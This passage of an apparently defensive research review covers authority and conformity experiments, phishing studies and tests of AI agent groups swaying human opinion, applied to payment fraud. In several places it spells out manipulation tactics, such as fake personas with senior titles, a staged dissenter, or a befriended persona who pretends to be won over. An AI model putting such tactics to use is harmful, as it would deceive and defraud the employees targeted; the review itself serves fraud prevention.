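The hospital experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966 is closer to a modern vishing call. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each one to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules prohibited telephone orders.

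All but one of the nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them. The pills were harmless. At another hospital, 31 of 33 nurses and student nurses who read the scenario said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, as it was with the Dutch survey, because these were different people with nothing at stake.

No one without a title telephoned with the same request, so the study cannot show how much the title "doctor" raised compliance. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed the overdose, while the rest noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when anyone refused, so the rule against telephone orders had little effect in practice.

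Rank and Jacobson repeated the call in 1977 with 18 nurses and got the opposite result. They used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, chose a familiar drug, Valium, and left the nurses free to consult colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the overdose. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, attributes the result to the chance to discuss the order. However, as Simply Psychology points out, three things changed at once, so nobody can say which of them reduced compliance.

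Of the three factors, the doctor's name is the least likely to have helped nurses refuse, because a known doctor should have been harder to refuse than a stranger. Compliance fell sharply even though the authority cue was, if anything, stronger. Knowing the drug probably mattered a good deal, since a nurse who has often given Valium will recognise an overdose. The result is encouraging for organisations that expect impostors to become more convincing, but it comes from only 18 people.

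Later simulations show that people may follow a wrong order even with colleagues present. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues had an actor playing a senior doctor give the wrong drug order to 48 hospital teams practising the resuscitation of a child. Each team had several trained members who could have spoken up, but half the teams followed the order. Teams did so more often when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically, though these are only associations.

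### Authority in phishing emails

An email usually conveys authority through a job title and a commanding tone. The recipient sees no uniform and has no one waiting in silence for an answer, so the effect should be smaller than in Milgram's or Bickman's experiments.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, examined nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. They rated each email for authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click on emails that contained authority cues. Although many employees were tested, the comparison rests on only nine emails, which also differed in subject and plausibility.

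*Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes a field experiment that sent phishing messages using different influence techniques to more than 2,600 people. Authority was the least effective technique, and people were more vulnerable to messages that left them feeling free to choose. But Halevi and colleagues (2015), also using real inboxes, found that authority was the most effective.

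Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, tried to settle the contradiction in a laboratory. They showed 121 Australian students 12 emails, some genuine, some ordinary phishing and some spear-phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient). Each type came in four forms: with an authority cue, with social proof, with scarcity (such as a deadline or limited places) and with none of these. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was okay to click on the link in each email.

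The students rated emails with authority cues about a third of a point safer than those with social proof or scarcity cues, so Butavicius and colleagues called authority the most effective strategy. But emails with authority cues scored only 0.2 points higher than emails with no strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among ordinary phishing emails, the students trusted those with no strategy most. The experiment is better evidence that social proof and scarcity backfired than that authority helped.

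The students found tailored (spear-phishing) emails much harder to detect than ordinary phishing. They judged 71% of spear-phishing links safe, compared with 37% of ordinary phishing links and 77% of genuine ones. Just over half doubted at least one spear-phishing link. They could not tell spear-phishing from genuine email when the emails contained an authority cue, and did somewhat better when the emails contained social proof.

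Social proof came last in this experiment, but the cue was weak. One email said that more than 1,000 students would study abroad that year and invited the reader to join them. That is an advertising claim about strangers, so defenders can learn little from the result about the effect of a named colleague who joins an email thread and vouches for the request, as in the TA453 attacks.

### Why the results conflict

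Much of the disagreement disappears once the subject of the email comes into the comparison. Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023), in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, asked 271 people in Britain to imagine working for a technology supplier and to say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, with and without authority cues:

| Subject of the email | Would respond, no technique | Would respond, authority cue | Gain in points |
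|---|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | 24% | 70% | 45 |
| Survey | 47% | 69% | 22 |
| Pay or leave | 51% | 71% | 19 |
| Loss of computer access | 37% | 43% | 6 |
| Invoice | 83% | 85% | 2 |

Authority cues raised compliance by about 19 points on average, but the effect was huge for conference invitations and absent for invoices, so testing only one of these messages would have been misleading. So many people answered the plain invoice that an authority cue could raise the response rate only slightly. That does not explain the result for the access warning, which most people ignored with or without the authority cue. Perhaps an order from a superior sounds odd in a message about a locked account.

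When Raywood-Burke and colleagues combined authority with urgency, the average response rate was about 59%, compared with 67% for authority alone. Participants were imagining how they would respond to text without addresses or links, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

How well a message fits the recipient's job probably explains a lot of this. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, studied four and a half years of phishing exercises in a real workplace and concluded that susceptibility depends on whether the message matches the recipient's work. An accounts clerk, for example, would find an unexpected invoice less strange than an engineer would.

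The industry also seems to matter. Tian, Jensen and Durcikova analysed simulated attacks on 10,967 people at 30 financial organisations and 15 others. Authority and social proof worked better in finance, while appeals to liking worked better elsewhere. They suggest that such differences explain some of the earlier contradictions. The comparison between industries was not randomised, so differences in staff or training may also have affected the results. Even so, weak effects found in experiments on students may not hold for bank staff.

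Some studies that found no effect were probably too small to detect one. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect of authority when strangers asked 118 Dutch employees for their office keys. With about 59 people in each group and roughly half of them complying, authority would have had to raise compliance by about 25 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed a 19-point increase nearly half the time. The authority cue may also have been redundant, because a stranger who walks into an office and asks for a key already seems to have business there.

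### What a defender can change

Milgram's volunteers, most of whom seem to have wanted to stop, found it easier to refuse when the person giving the order was farther away, but distance did not help Hofling's nurses, who saw no reason to refuse. Most fraudulent requests already arrive from a distance, so an organisation gains little from distance alone. It can also let employees end any call before acting on it, so that nobody has to refuse a superior who is still listening. No experiment described here tested such a rule, but it follows from the evidence on confrontation.

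The chance to consult others has better support, from Milgram's experiment with refusing peers and from Rank and Jacobson's study. The results for Burger's single dissenter and for the hospital teams are reasons not to rely on whoever is nearby. An employee is more likely to get a useful answer from someone whose job includes questioning unusual requests and who risks nothing by doing so.

Knowing a rule protects staff little if senior people routinely break it, as the doctors did in Hofling's hospital. A finance director who occasionally asks staff to skip a check makes an impostor's request to skip one look normal. Staff also need to know the work itself, as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study knew Valium. Someone who has seen how the company pays for acquisitions is better able to notice a fraudulent request to pay for one.

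Competing authority may be the most useful of the four because employees do not need to be brave to refuse. When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, most volunteers stopped, and they were still obeying one of them. A company can create a similar conflict by having the chief executive order staff in advance to refuse any payment that skips the checks, including one he appears to request himself. The comparison is imperfect because the second experimenter was in the room and spoke up at the time, whereas staff can easily forget a policy signed months earlier during a call. A duty manager who can hold any payment, and whom staff can reach at once, would be closer to what Milgram tested. At a bank like Fideuram, that manager would need the power to hold even a payment ordered by the chairman.

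## How far apparent agreement changes judgement

In Milgram's experiments, seeing two peers refuse to continue changed more volunteers' behaviour than being urged on by two peers. Similarly, in Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments a decade earlier, one dissenter removed most of a unanimous group's influence, whereas adding more people to the group soon stopped making any difference.

### Asch's experiments

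Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, gave a line-matching task to groups of seven to nine college students, who called out their answers in the order they sat. All but one member of each group secretly worked with Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of the others answer before his turn. The wrong lines were at least three quarters of an inch too long or too short, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

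Asch tested 123 subjects, and 36.8% of their answers were wrong on the 12 rounds in which the group gave a wrong answer. People often misquote this figure as the share of subjects who conformed. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group, while some did so nearly every time, and most continued as they had started. This variation helps an attacker who can approach many employees, because he only has to find the ones who yield.

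In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had decided they were wrong and the group was right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. Many had suspected the others were "sheep" copying the first person to speak, but went along anyway. So doubting that the others' answers were independent did not always stop people from conforming. Everyone who yielded also underestimated how often they had done it.

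Asch then varied the size of the group. Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate then levelled off, and 15 opponents had no more effect than three.

Breaking the group's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch told one of his helpers to choose a line that was even further off than the majority's choice. A colleague who objects to a payment may therefore make it easier for others to object, even if the colleague's reason is mistaken.

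A milder dissenter, whose answer lay between the majority's and the correct one, reduced the majority's effect by only about a third. Most of the subjects' remaining errors were moderate, like his. Someone who controls a whole synthetic group can also supply such a dissenter. For example, a persona who questions the size of a payment, but not whether to pay it, might leave the target feeling that somebody had already raised the concerns.

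In one version of Asch's experiment, an ally answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When he then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level Asch had found among subjects without an ally. Errors rose less when he instead left the room for an appointment. A colleague who voices a doubt and then lets the group talk her out of it may therefore leave the target no better protected than if she had said nothing.

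### How well the results have held up

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's task with 4,627 people in 17 countries. On average, 29% of answers given under group pressure were wrong, and the closest copies of Asch's procedure averaged 25%. Results from individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Chance explains part of this spread, since an exact repetition of Asch's early work could easily have come out ten percentage points higher or lower.

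Conformity in the American experiments had declined since the 1950s. It was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual, but most of the subjects were students, so this is weak evidence about how employees in a particular office of a multinational company would behave. Americans yielded less to people from outside their own group, so fake colleagues should have more influence than fake strangers.

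Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the majority could not see their answers, but they found no significant difference. Only 14 of the experiments they compared hid the answers, and these differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Deutsch and Gerard had found that people conformed slightly less when their answers were hidden.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 students, each of whom sat with five helpers. The students gave wrong answers 33% of the time when they weren't paid for accuracy, and 25% of the time when they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Intelligence and self-esteem did not reliably predict who would yield, so an organisation probably can't solve the problem by testing job applicants for either.

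The same groups also answered yes or no to five political questions. After the helpers had all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% after the helpers had all said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions, which Franzen and Mader consider strikingly close to the result for the lines. But this gap compares students who heard a unanimous yes with students who heard a unanimous no, so each group of helpers may have moved students only half that far from what they would have said alone.

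One franc is also a small reward compared with keeping a job, and earlier studies of higher stakes had mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment on eyewitness memory in which Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the best performers. When the task was easy, the prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%. When it was hard, people who could win the prize conformed more. In an online quiz with 391 participants, Bhanot and Williamson also found that payment made people choose the most popular answer more often.

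This is reasonable, because someone who badly wants to be right and cannot work out the answer should pay attention to what others think. But a request to help with an unfamiliar acquisition is hard to judge and the stakes are high, so a conscientious employee may rely more than a careless one on people who appear to be colleagues.

### What each extra voice adds

The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general formula for the effect of numbers, which Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, applied to conformity. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, gives it as:

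*impact = s × N^t*

Here N is the number of people exerting influence, s is a constant that depends on the setting, and t is a number below 1. If s is 10 and t is 0.5, N^t is the square root of N, so one voice has an impact of 10, four voices have an impact of 20, and nine have an impact of 30. Each added voice adds less than the one before, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of what the first did.

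In Latané's theory, the status of the people exerting influence multiplies the effect of their number. In *Cross-modality matches suggest anticipated stage fright a multiplicative power function*, Latané and Harkins (1976) showed people photographs of audiences of 1 to 16 and asked them to indicate how tense they would feel performing in front of each by adjusting the loudness of a tone or the brightness of a light. Tension rose with audience size to the power of about 0.6, and audiences of 37-year-olds produced two to three times as much tension as audiences of teenagers. On those figures, one 37-year-old would produce as much tension as three to six teenagers. The study measured stage fright rather than conformity, but the result suggests that a fraudster may gain more by giving one persona a senior title than by adding another junior one.

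For conformity experiments, researchers usually set t at about 0.45. The table compares the formula's predictions with Asch's results. Impact is the percentage of wrong answers, and s is chosen so that the prediction matches Asch's result for a group of three.

| People giving the wrong answer | Errors in Asch's experiment | Errors the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 26% |
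| 3 | 31.8% | 32% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 36% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 47% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 66% |

The formula gives the first opponent far too much influence. It also predicts that errors double as the number of opponents rises from three to 15, where Asch found no change. Asch's figures are also somewhat uncertain. Bond points out that Asch first gave the size of his largest group as 16 and later as 10 to 15.

Bond pooled 125 experiments and found that, once a person faced at least two opponents, no curve relating group size to influence fitted noticeably better than a straight line. The slope depended on the setting. Larger groups had only slightly more influence when people answered publicly. Group size mattered more when people sat in separate booths and answered privately, although only ten experiments tested this. In four experiments where people sat with the group but answered privately, larger groups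 had less influence than smaller ones. Bond suggests that so much agreement may have looked suspicious.

A plausible reason is that people in a booth treat the others' answers mainly as evidence, so each extra answer adds some weight. People in a room also want to avoid embarrassment, and disagreeing with three people may be nearly as embarrassing as disagreeing with eight. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reviews research consistent with this explanation, which found that normative influence is weak online but people still take information from strangers. Extra personas would then help a fraudster more in an email thread or a chat channel than on a video call, where two or three may be enough. Hardly any of these experiments used more than nine opponents, so they offer little guidance on a campaign with thousands of personas.

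### Whether people notice that voices are not independent

In the earlier supplier payment example, confirmations from colleagues who always copied the first colleague added no evidence. People give less weight to sources that seem connected, but they judge the connection largely by appearances.

In experiments published in 1977, David Wilder had students watch a videotape of people giving their opinions. He kept the arguments the same but varied the number of speakers and whether he described them as groups or as unrelated individuals. According to his summary in *Homogeneity of Jurors* (Wilder, 1978), six speakers had the most influence when he presented them as three pairs, less as two groups of three, and least as a single group of six. Bond reports that speakers whom Wilder called a discussion group also had less influence than the same number of unrelated individuals, even though the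 group's members had formed their opinions before any discussion.

Wilder then tried a more realistic case. He asked 144 students to read about a child burned by a faulty vaporiser. The child's parents were suing the manufacturer. The students heard a tape of eight jurors who all blamed the mother. Everyone heard the same tape, but Wilder varied what he told them about the jurors' race and type of job. The students rated the jurors' independence and the mother's blame on scales from 1 to 12.

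| How Wilder described the eight jurors | Average rating of their independence | Average blame placed on the mother |
|---|---|---|
| All of the same race and type of job | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Two groups of four | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Four groups of two | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The students inferred that the jurors were independent because they differed in race and job, though these differences did not show whether any juror had swayed another. Such variety is easy to invent. A chief executive, an outside lawyer and a stock exchange seem more independent than three people from the finance department, and the frauds described earlier used similar mixes of people and institutions.

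Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty reported in 1981 that three people who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one person who gave all three. Their explanation was that listeners think harder when a new person speaks. The extra thought helps only if the arguments are good, and extra speakers made weak arguments less persuasive. In 1987 Harkins and Petty found that the advantage of several speakers disappeared when students believed the speakers had worked together as a committee. Like Wilder's students, theirs responded to an explicit label, which a fraudster would omit.

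Scientific American describes a study by Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, in which participants read records of a focus group and estimated how its members, and people in general, felt about an issue. They judged an opinion more popular if it appeared several times, even when the same person had expressed it each time. PsyBlog's *Loudest Voice = Majority Opinion* reports that one person repeating an opinion three times had 90% of the effect of three people expressing it.

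In Weaver and colleagues' six experiments, people who heard one person repeat an opinion thought it was more common in the group, even when they knew that only one person had expressed it. Repetition made the opinion familiar, and people took familiarity as a sign that it was common. Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007) reports that the effect was strongest in people who knew nothing about the group's views beforehand. This suggests that new employees may be more exposed than long-serving ones. However, the experiments measured what people thought others believed, and someone can overestimate how popular a view is without coming to share it.

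In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read several news articles about the prospects for Japan's economy, most of which made the same forecast. The agreeing articles each relied on a different primary source for some participants and all relied on the same one for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the forecast, even when participants had just said that agreement among separate sources was more believable than agreement based on a single source.

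Later evidence is less bleak. Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, found the same failure when readers could not clearly tell whether the original sources were independent. When the researchers made the independence obvious, people were more confident in a real consensus than in a single repeated source. Readers may also have had a reason to give the repeated source some credit. Coady's objection applies here too, since several journalists who quote one economist have each apparently decided that she is worth quoting.

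These experiments suggest that people can give less weight to connected sources when somebody points out the connection, but mostly do not look for it themselves. A synthetic group is designed so that nobody will point out the connection between its members.

### Norm messages outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from students answering questions that did not matter to them. Hotels, electricity companies and governments have tested social proof in everyday life, usually by telling people what most others do.

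The best-known tests, reported in *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008), used cards in the bathrooms of an American hotel to ask guests to reuse their towels. About 35% did so when the card appealed to the environment, and 44% when it said that most other guests reused theirs. In a second experiment, the most effective card referred to previous guests in the same room, and 49% reused their towels, compared with 37% for the environmental card. It's odd that previous occupants had so much influence, since they have no expertise in towel reuse and will never know what the present guest does.

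When Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the test in two German hotels, cards saying that other guests reused their towels worked no better than an environmental appeal. Reuse was already high there, which left less room for improvement. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) combined seven towel experiments and concluded that together they supported a real effect, although several of the individual results were unconvincing.

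Much larger trials have tested letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. In *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011), Allcott studied about 600,000 American households and found that the letters cut electricity use by an average of 2%. The letters also contained advice on saving energy, so the comparison may not account for the whole reduction. Allcott later examined 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. Results from the first ten substantially overstated how well the letters would work in the other 101, partly because the companies that adopted them first tended to serve areas where they worked best.

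The effects of other behavioural interventions have shrunk in a similar way. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials by two organisations that design such interventions for governments. Take-up rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the government trials. The interventions included reminders and simpler letters as well as norm messages. Academic journals had also preferred to publish striking results, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary mass mailing achieves.

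A printed claim about strangers therefore seems to be a weak cue, and social proof also did poorly in the student phishing experiment described earlier. Even so, an increase of 1.4 percentage points would give an attacker who writes to 10,000 people 140 more victims. None of these trials tested several apparent colleagues who answer questions and wait for a reply. That situation is closer to Asch's classroom experiments, where the effects were much larger.

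### Dissent, early answers and tracing the sources

The strongest result for a defender is that an ally helps people resist a unanimous group. An employee facing such a group needs one real person who is free to disagree, even if that person doesn't know the right answer. The effect may be weaker when someone in authority is pressing for action, since a single dissenter made no clear difference to obedience in Burger's study. Asch's experiment with a partner who deserted to the majority suggests that the employee should tell the colleague about the request but keep her off the call, where the group could win her over too.

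Private answers help if people give them before hearing the group. Letting staff vote anonymously afterwards may do little, judging by Bond and Smith's results. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down their own answers first made about a quarter as many errors. An organisation could ask each person who approves a payment to record a decision and a reason before seeing what anyone else decided. Many approval systems instead show the second approver that the first has agreed. Recording a view early is less useful when the approver has no evidence of her own, as when the request concerns a secret acquisition, but she can at least record that she has none.

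Telling staff that independent sources are better evidence than repeated ones will probably not be enough, since Yousif's participants already knew this. Somebody has to trace each confirmation to its origin by asking how each person knows about the deal and who put the employee in touch with them. All the people the requester introduced, copied in or recommended then count together as one source, even if they have different jobs. Conner's *The Sound of One Trap Flapping* reports Weaver's advice to managers to seek opinions from people who accurately represent the larger group. For a suspicious payment, that means the employee should choose whom to ask. Nobody seems to have tested this way of counting in a workplace, but it takes only a few minutes, and a fraudster cannot get around it by adding more personas.

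## What happens when the group consists of AI agents

When a group openly consists of AI agents, people can tell without investigating that its opinions may have a common source. One operator may have set up every agent, so five that agree may provide no more evidence than one. Adding agents should therefore barely affect people who treat agreement purely as evidence. In several experiments, adding agents did affect participants, though less reliably than adding people did in Asch's experiments.

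### Robots and the line test

The earliest tests gave Asch's line task to groups of robots and found little evidence that people conform to them. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these tests. Brandstetter and colleagues had four humanoid robots give the same wrong answer. They also ran the task with human actors, and people went along with the actors but not with the robots. Shiomi and Hagita used robots that synchronised their movements, looking at one another before they answered, but people still did not conform significantly.

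Salomons and colleagues suspected that the task was too easy, since anyone can see which line is right and has no particular reason to trust a robot's eyesight. They switched to a card game with no obvious answer. Each participant played with three snowman-shaped toy robots about 15 cm tall. Each round began with a word, such as "irony", and the participant chose the best match from six drawings. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a plausible card that differed from the participant's. All 30 participants could change their answer after choosing, but only half saw how many votes each card had before deciding whether to change.

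Participants who saw the votes switched to the robots' card in 29% of those six rounds, compared with 6% for those who did not. When Salomons and colleagues asked why, 69% of the people who had seen the votes mentioned the robots' intelligence or the wisdom of majorities, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. In the one round where every participant preferred the same card, nobody switched. These results suggest informational influence, but the people who saw the votes also gave higher ratings when asked directly about pressure, and those who felt the most pressure tended to switch the most. Participants may have left pressure out of their written answers because they didn't want to admit that a toy had pressured them.

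The robots lost influence when they made mistakes. Participants who had switched when the robots were wrong switched again at the next opportunity only 29% of the time, compared with 55% when the robots had been right. These rates are rough because only fifteen people played this version, and fraud victims seldom get such quick feedback.

Shiomi and Hagita, in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant’s Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, used lines again, but with differences of only one to three millimetres. They tested 54 people, each with two, four or six robots. People gave the robots' wrong answer more often with six robots than with two or four, whereas in Asch's groups the effect had levelled off at three. Some of these errors must reflect how hard it was to tell the lines apart, but nobody did the task without robots, so we can't tell how many. Women went along more often than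 men, a difference that Salomons and colleagues did not find. People who faced six robots reported no more influence from them than people who faced two.

### Five agents with one set of arguments

Conversational chatbots are closer to a synthetic group than toy robots are. Song and colleagues tested whether the number of agents matters when the content stays the same. They randomly assigned 94 people to talk with one, three or five agents about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. They told everyone the agents were AI. The agents shared the participant's view on one question and opposed it on the other.

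The agents' arguments came from a fixed script. A single agent presented all of them, while groups of three or five took turns, so the arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions.

People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents had no more effect than three, and did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. The number of agents made no difference to opinions on self-driving cars, so the effect came mainly from the question about video games.

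The pressure people felt followed a different pattern. Participants rated it on a seven-point scale, and the average rose from 3.1 with one agent to 3.8 with five on self-driving cars, and from 2.9 to 3.7 on video games. Their ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Answers to open questions looked similar:

| Share of participants who... | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
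|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Said that disagreeing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Found disagreeing agents' arguments accurate and convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |

People who faced five agents were the most likely to say they had changed their minds, but their ratings did not change the most. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents provoked reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. However, they did not measure reactance, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference between three agents and five may be due to chance.

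Their results for agreeing agents are a reason to suspect chance. Five agents who shared a participant's view made that view more extreme by 0.58 points, one agent by 0.25 and three by only 0.13. There is no obvious reason why three supporters should have less effect than one. In a separate experiment by the same research group, people discussed two paintings with one or five agents, and the five shifted opinions significantly more (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *The More, the Stronger?*). Defenders should therefore not assume that a large synthetic group will be less persuasive than a small one.

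Age may explain some of the extra pressure. The people who faced five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group, younger participants reported more pressure. On the topic of self-driving cars, reported pressure fell by about 0.035 points per year of age, so the age gap could account for roughly 0.23 of the 0.70-point difference between five agents and one.

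The host, an additional agent that ran the discussion, also seems to have contributed. Two participants recalled feeling like outsiders when it pointed out that the other agents all agreed. Another participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. In a real meeting, whoever sums up the group's opinion can also make one person's doubt look isolated.

### Moving towards the agents or away from them

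In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied the pattern of agreement among the agents rather than their number. They put 127 people from Britain and the United States into a group chat with three AI agents for four rounds. Some participants faced three agents who opposed them throughout. Others faced one constant opponent and two supporters. The rest began with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides one after the other in the last two rounds.

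Each participant discussed a factual question, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and a question of preference, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip. After every round they marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50.

Lee and Lee then measured change in two ways. Absolute change is how far someone moved, while signed change also records whether they moved towards or away from the agents. If one person moves 20 points towards the agents and another moves 20 points away, their average absolute change is 20 points and their average signed change is zero.

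On factual claims, three constant opponents produced the most absolute change, meaning change in either direction. By the last round, they had produced about one standard deviation more change than gradually spreading opposition and three quarters of one more than a lone opponent, both large differences for this kind of experiment. On matters of preference, the three arrangements hardly differed. But signed change, which measures net movement towards the opponents' position, did not differ reliably between the arrangements on either type of question, so the unanimous group was not reliably more persuasive.

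The paths people took on factual claims show how mixed the movement was:

| On factual claims | Three constant opponents | One opponent, two supporters | Opposition that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moved towards the opposing view | 24% | 33% | 19% |
| Always moved away from it | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Moved in both directions | 59% | 53% | 63% |
| Changed sides at least once | 46% | 26% | 37% |

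Nearly half of the people who faced three opponents changed sides at some point, compared with about a quarter of those who faced one. This difference was not statistically significant, but with just over 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even a temporary change of mind could help an attacker, who may need it to last only until the person approves a payment. He loses little from people who become more resistant, since he can abandon them.

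*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, concludes that majority agreement "inflates confidence". The full results are weaker, because people who faced three opponents became more confident on factual claims, but not reliably more so than people in the other two arrangements.

Another problem with the experiment, which Song and colleagues avoided, is that the extra movement may have come from the arguments rather than from agreement among the opposing agents. Three opposing agents gave more arguments against the participant's view than one did, and when only one agent opposed the participant, the other two argued for the participant's view.

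### Why one study found pressure and the other found facts

Song and colleagues found that adding agents increased social pressure but not perceived information. Lee and Lee found the largest effects on factual questions, where information should matter most. Differences in experimental design explain much of this apparent conflict. The agents in Song's experiment shared a fixed script, so additional agents could add little except pressure, while those in Lee and Lee's experiment could bring new arguments.

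The choice of questions may explain more of the difference between the two experiments. Song and colleagues found an effect on opinions about whether violent games make young people violent, which is largely a question of fact, but none on whether to allow self-driving cars, which depends more on what risks a person is willing to accept. The two experiments' results may therefore be consistent with each other on when a group of agents changes opinions, although two questions are very little evidence.

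It is also somewhat unclear what Song and colleagues' ratings of informational influence measured. One statement participants rated was that the agents' opinion had influenced their decision. Someone who gave in to pressure could agree with that, and someone who took the agents' agreement as evidence might not have noticed doing so. Lee and Lee's participants did not report their own behaviour accurately either. How much they said they had complied did not differ between the three arrangements, though how far their opinions moved clearly did. Those with a favourable attitude to AI said they had complied more, but their opinions did not move further than anyone else's.

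The robot experiments fit this account only partly. In the card game, people sometimes followed the robots when no answer was obvious, but never in the one round when the participants all preferred the same card. However, Shiomi and Hagita point out that the robots in Brandstetter and colleagues' study had no significant effect even on difficult questions. If the account is right, the decisions most at risk in an organisation are those where an employee has no evidence of her own, such as whether a supplier has changed banks or whether a software update is safe.

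### An ally who gives in

Not every AI agent in a group has to be a persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI agent try to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or more balanced meals. Some participants also had an AI companion who seemed to be in the same position as they were.

A quarter of the participants talked to the persuader alone. For the others, a second agent, Yuu, joined the conversation and was sceptical at first. Yuu either agreed with the persuader in the third of five turns or stayed sceptical to the end. Before the persuasion began, some participants chatted with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

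People's own acceptance, which they rated turn by turn afterwards, jumped at the moment Yuu gave in. That looks like strong evidence of conformity, but Yuu's early doubts had held them back at first, so part of the jump made up lost ground. The comparison with people who had no companion is more informative:

| Companion | Change in attitude compared with no companion (five-point scale) | Statistically significant? |
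|---|---|---|
| Chatted first, then was persuaded | +0.27 | No |
| Was persuaded, no chat first | −0.16 | No |
| Chatted first, then held out | −0.36 | Yes |

The persuader did much better when the companion gave in than when the companion refused. Compared with having no companion, only a refusal made a clear difference, and it reduced the persuader's success. This matches the human experiments, in which a dissenter reduced conformity more than extra supporters increased it.

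Among people whose companion gave in, those who had first had a friendly chat with it changed their attitude by 0.43 points more than those who had not. A fraudster could use this by having one persona befriend the target, share her doubts and then appear to be won over. This tactic resembles the version of Asch's experiment in which the subject's partner switched to the majority's side, except that the attacker controls the partner from the start.

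The experiment probably made the effect of Yuu's change of mind look larger than it would be elsewhere. Before the chat, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, so they knew what to watch for. They also reported how they would like to eat in future, but nobody checked what they ate.

### Groups in which nobody knows who is AI

In all these experiments people knew what they were talking to, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid this from players in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. They formed groups of 24 players containing between zero and 18 AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the two players in each random pair described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

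The group with three agents ended up with slightly more similar descriptions than an all-human group. Groups with eight or 12 agents agreed less. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but mainly because the people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, which was to list triangles and squares. Groups that people dominated settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

Afterwards, participants reviewed some of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and said how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. In groups where at most half the members were agents, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing when the description was close to what the rest of the group was using. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance towards AI partners disappeared, even though people there were less happy with the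 description the group had settled on.

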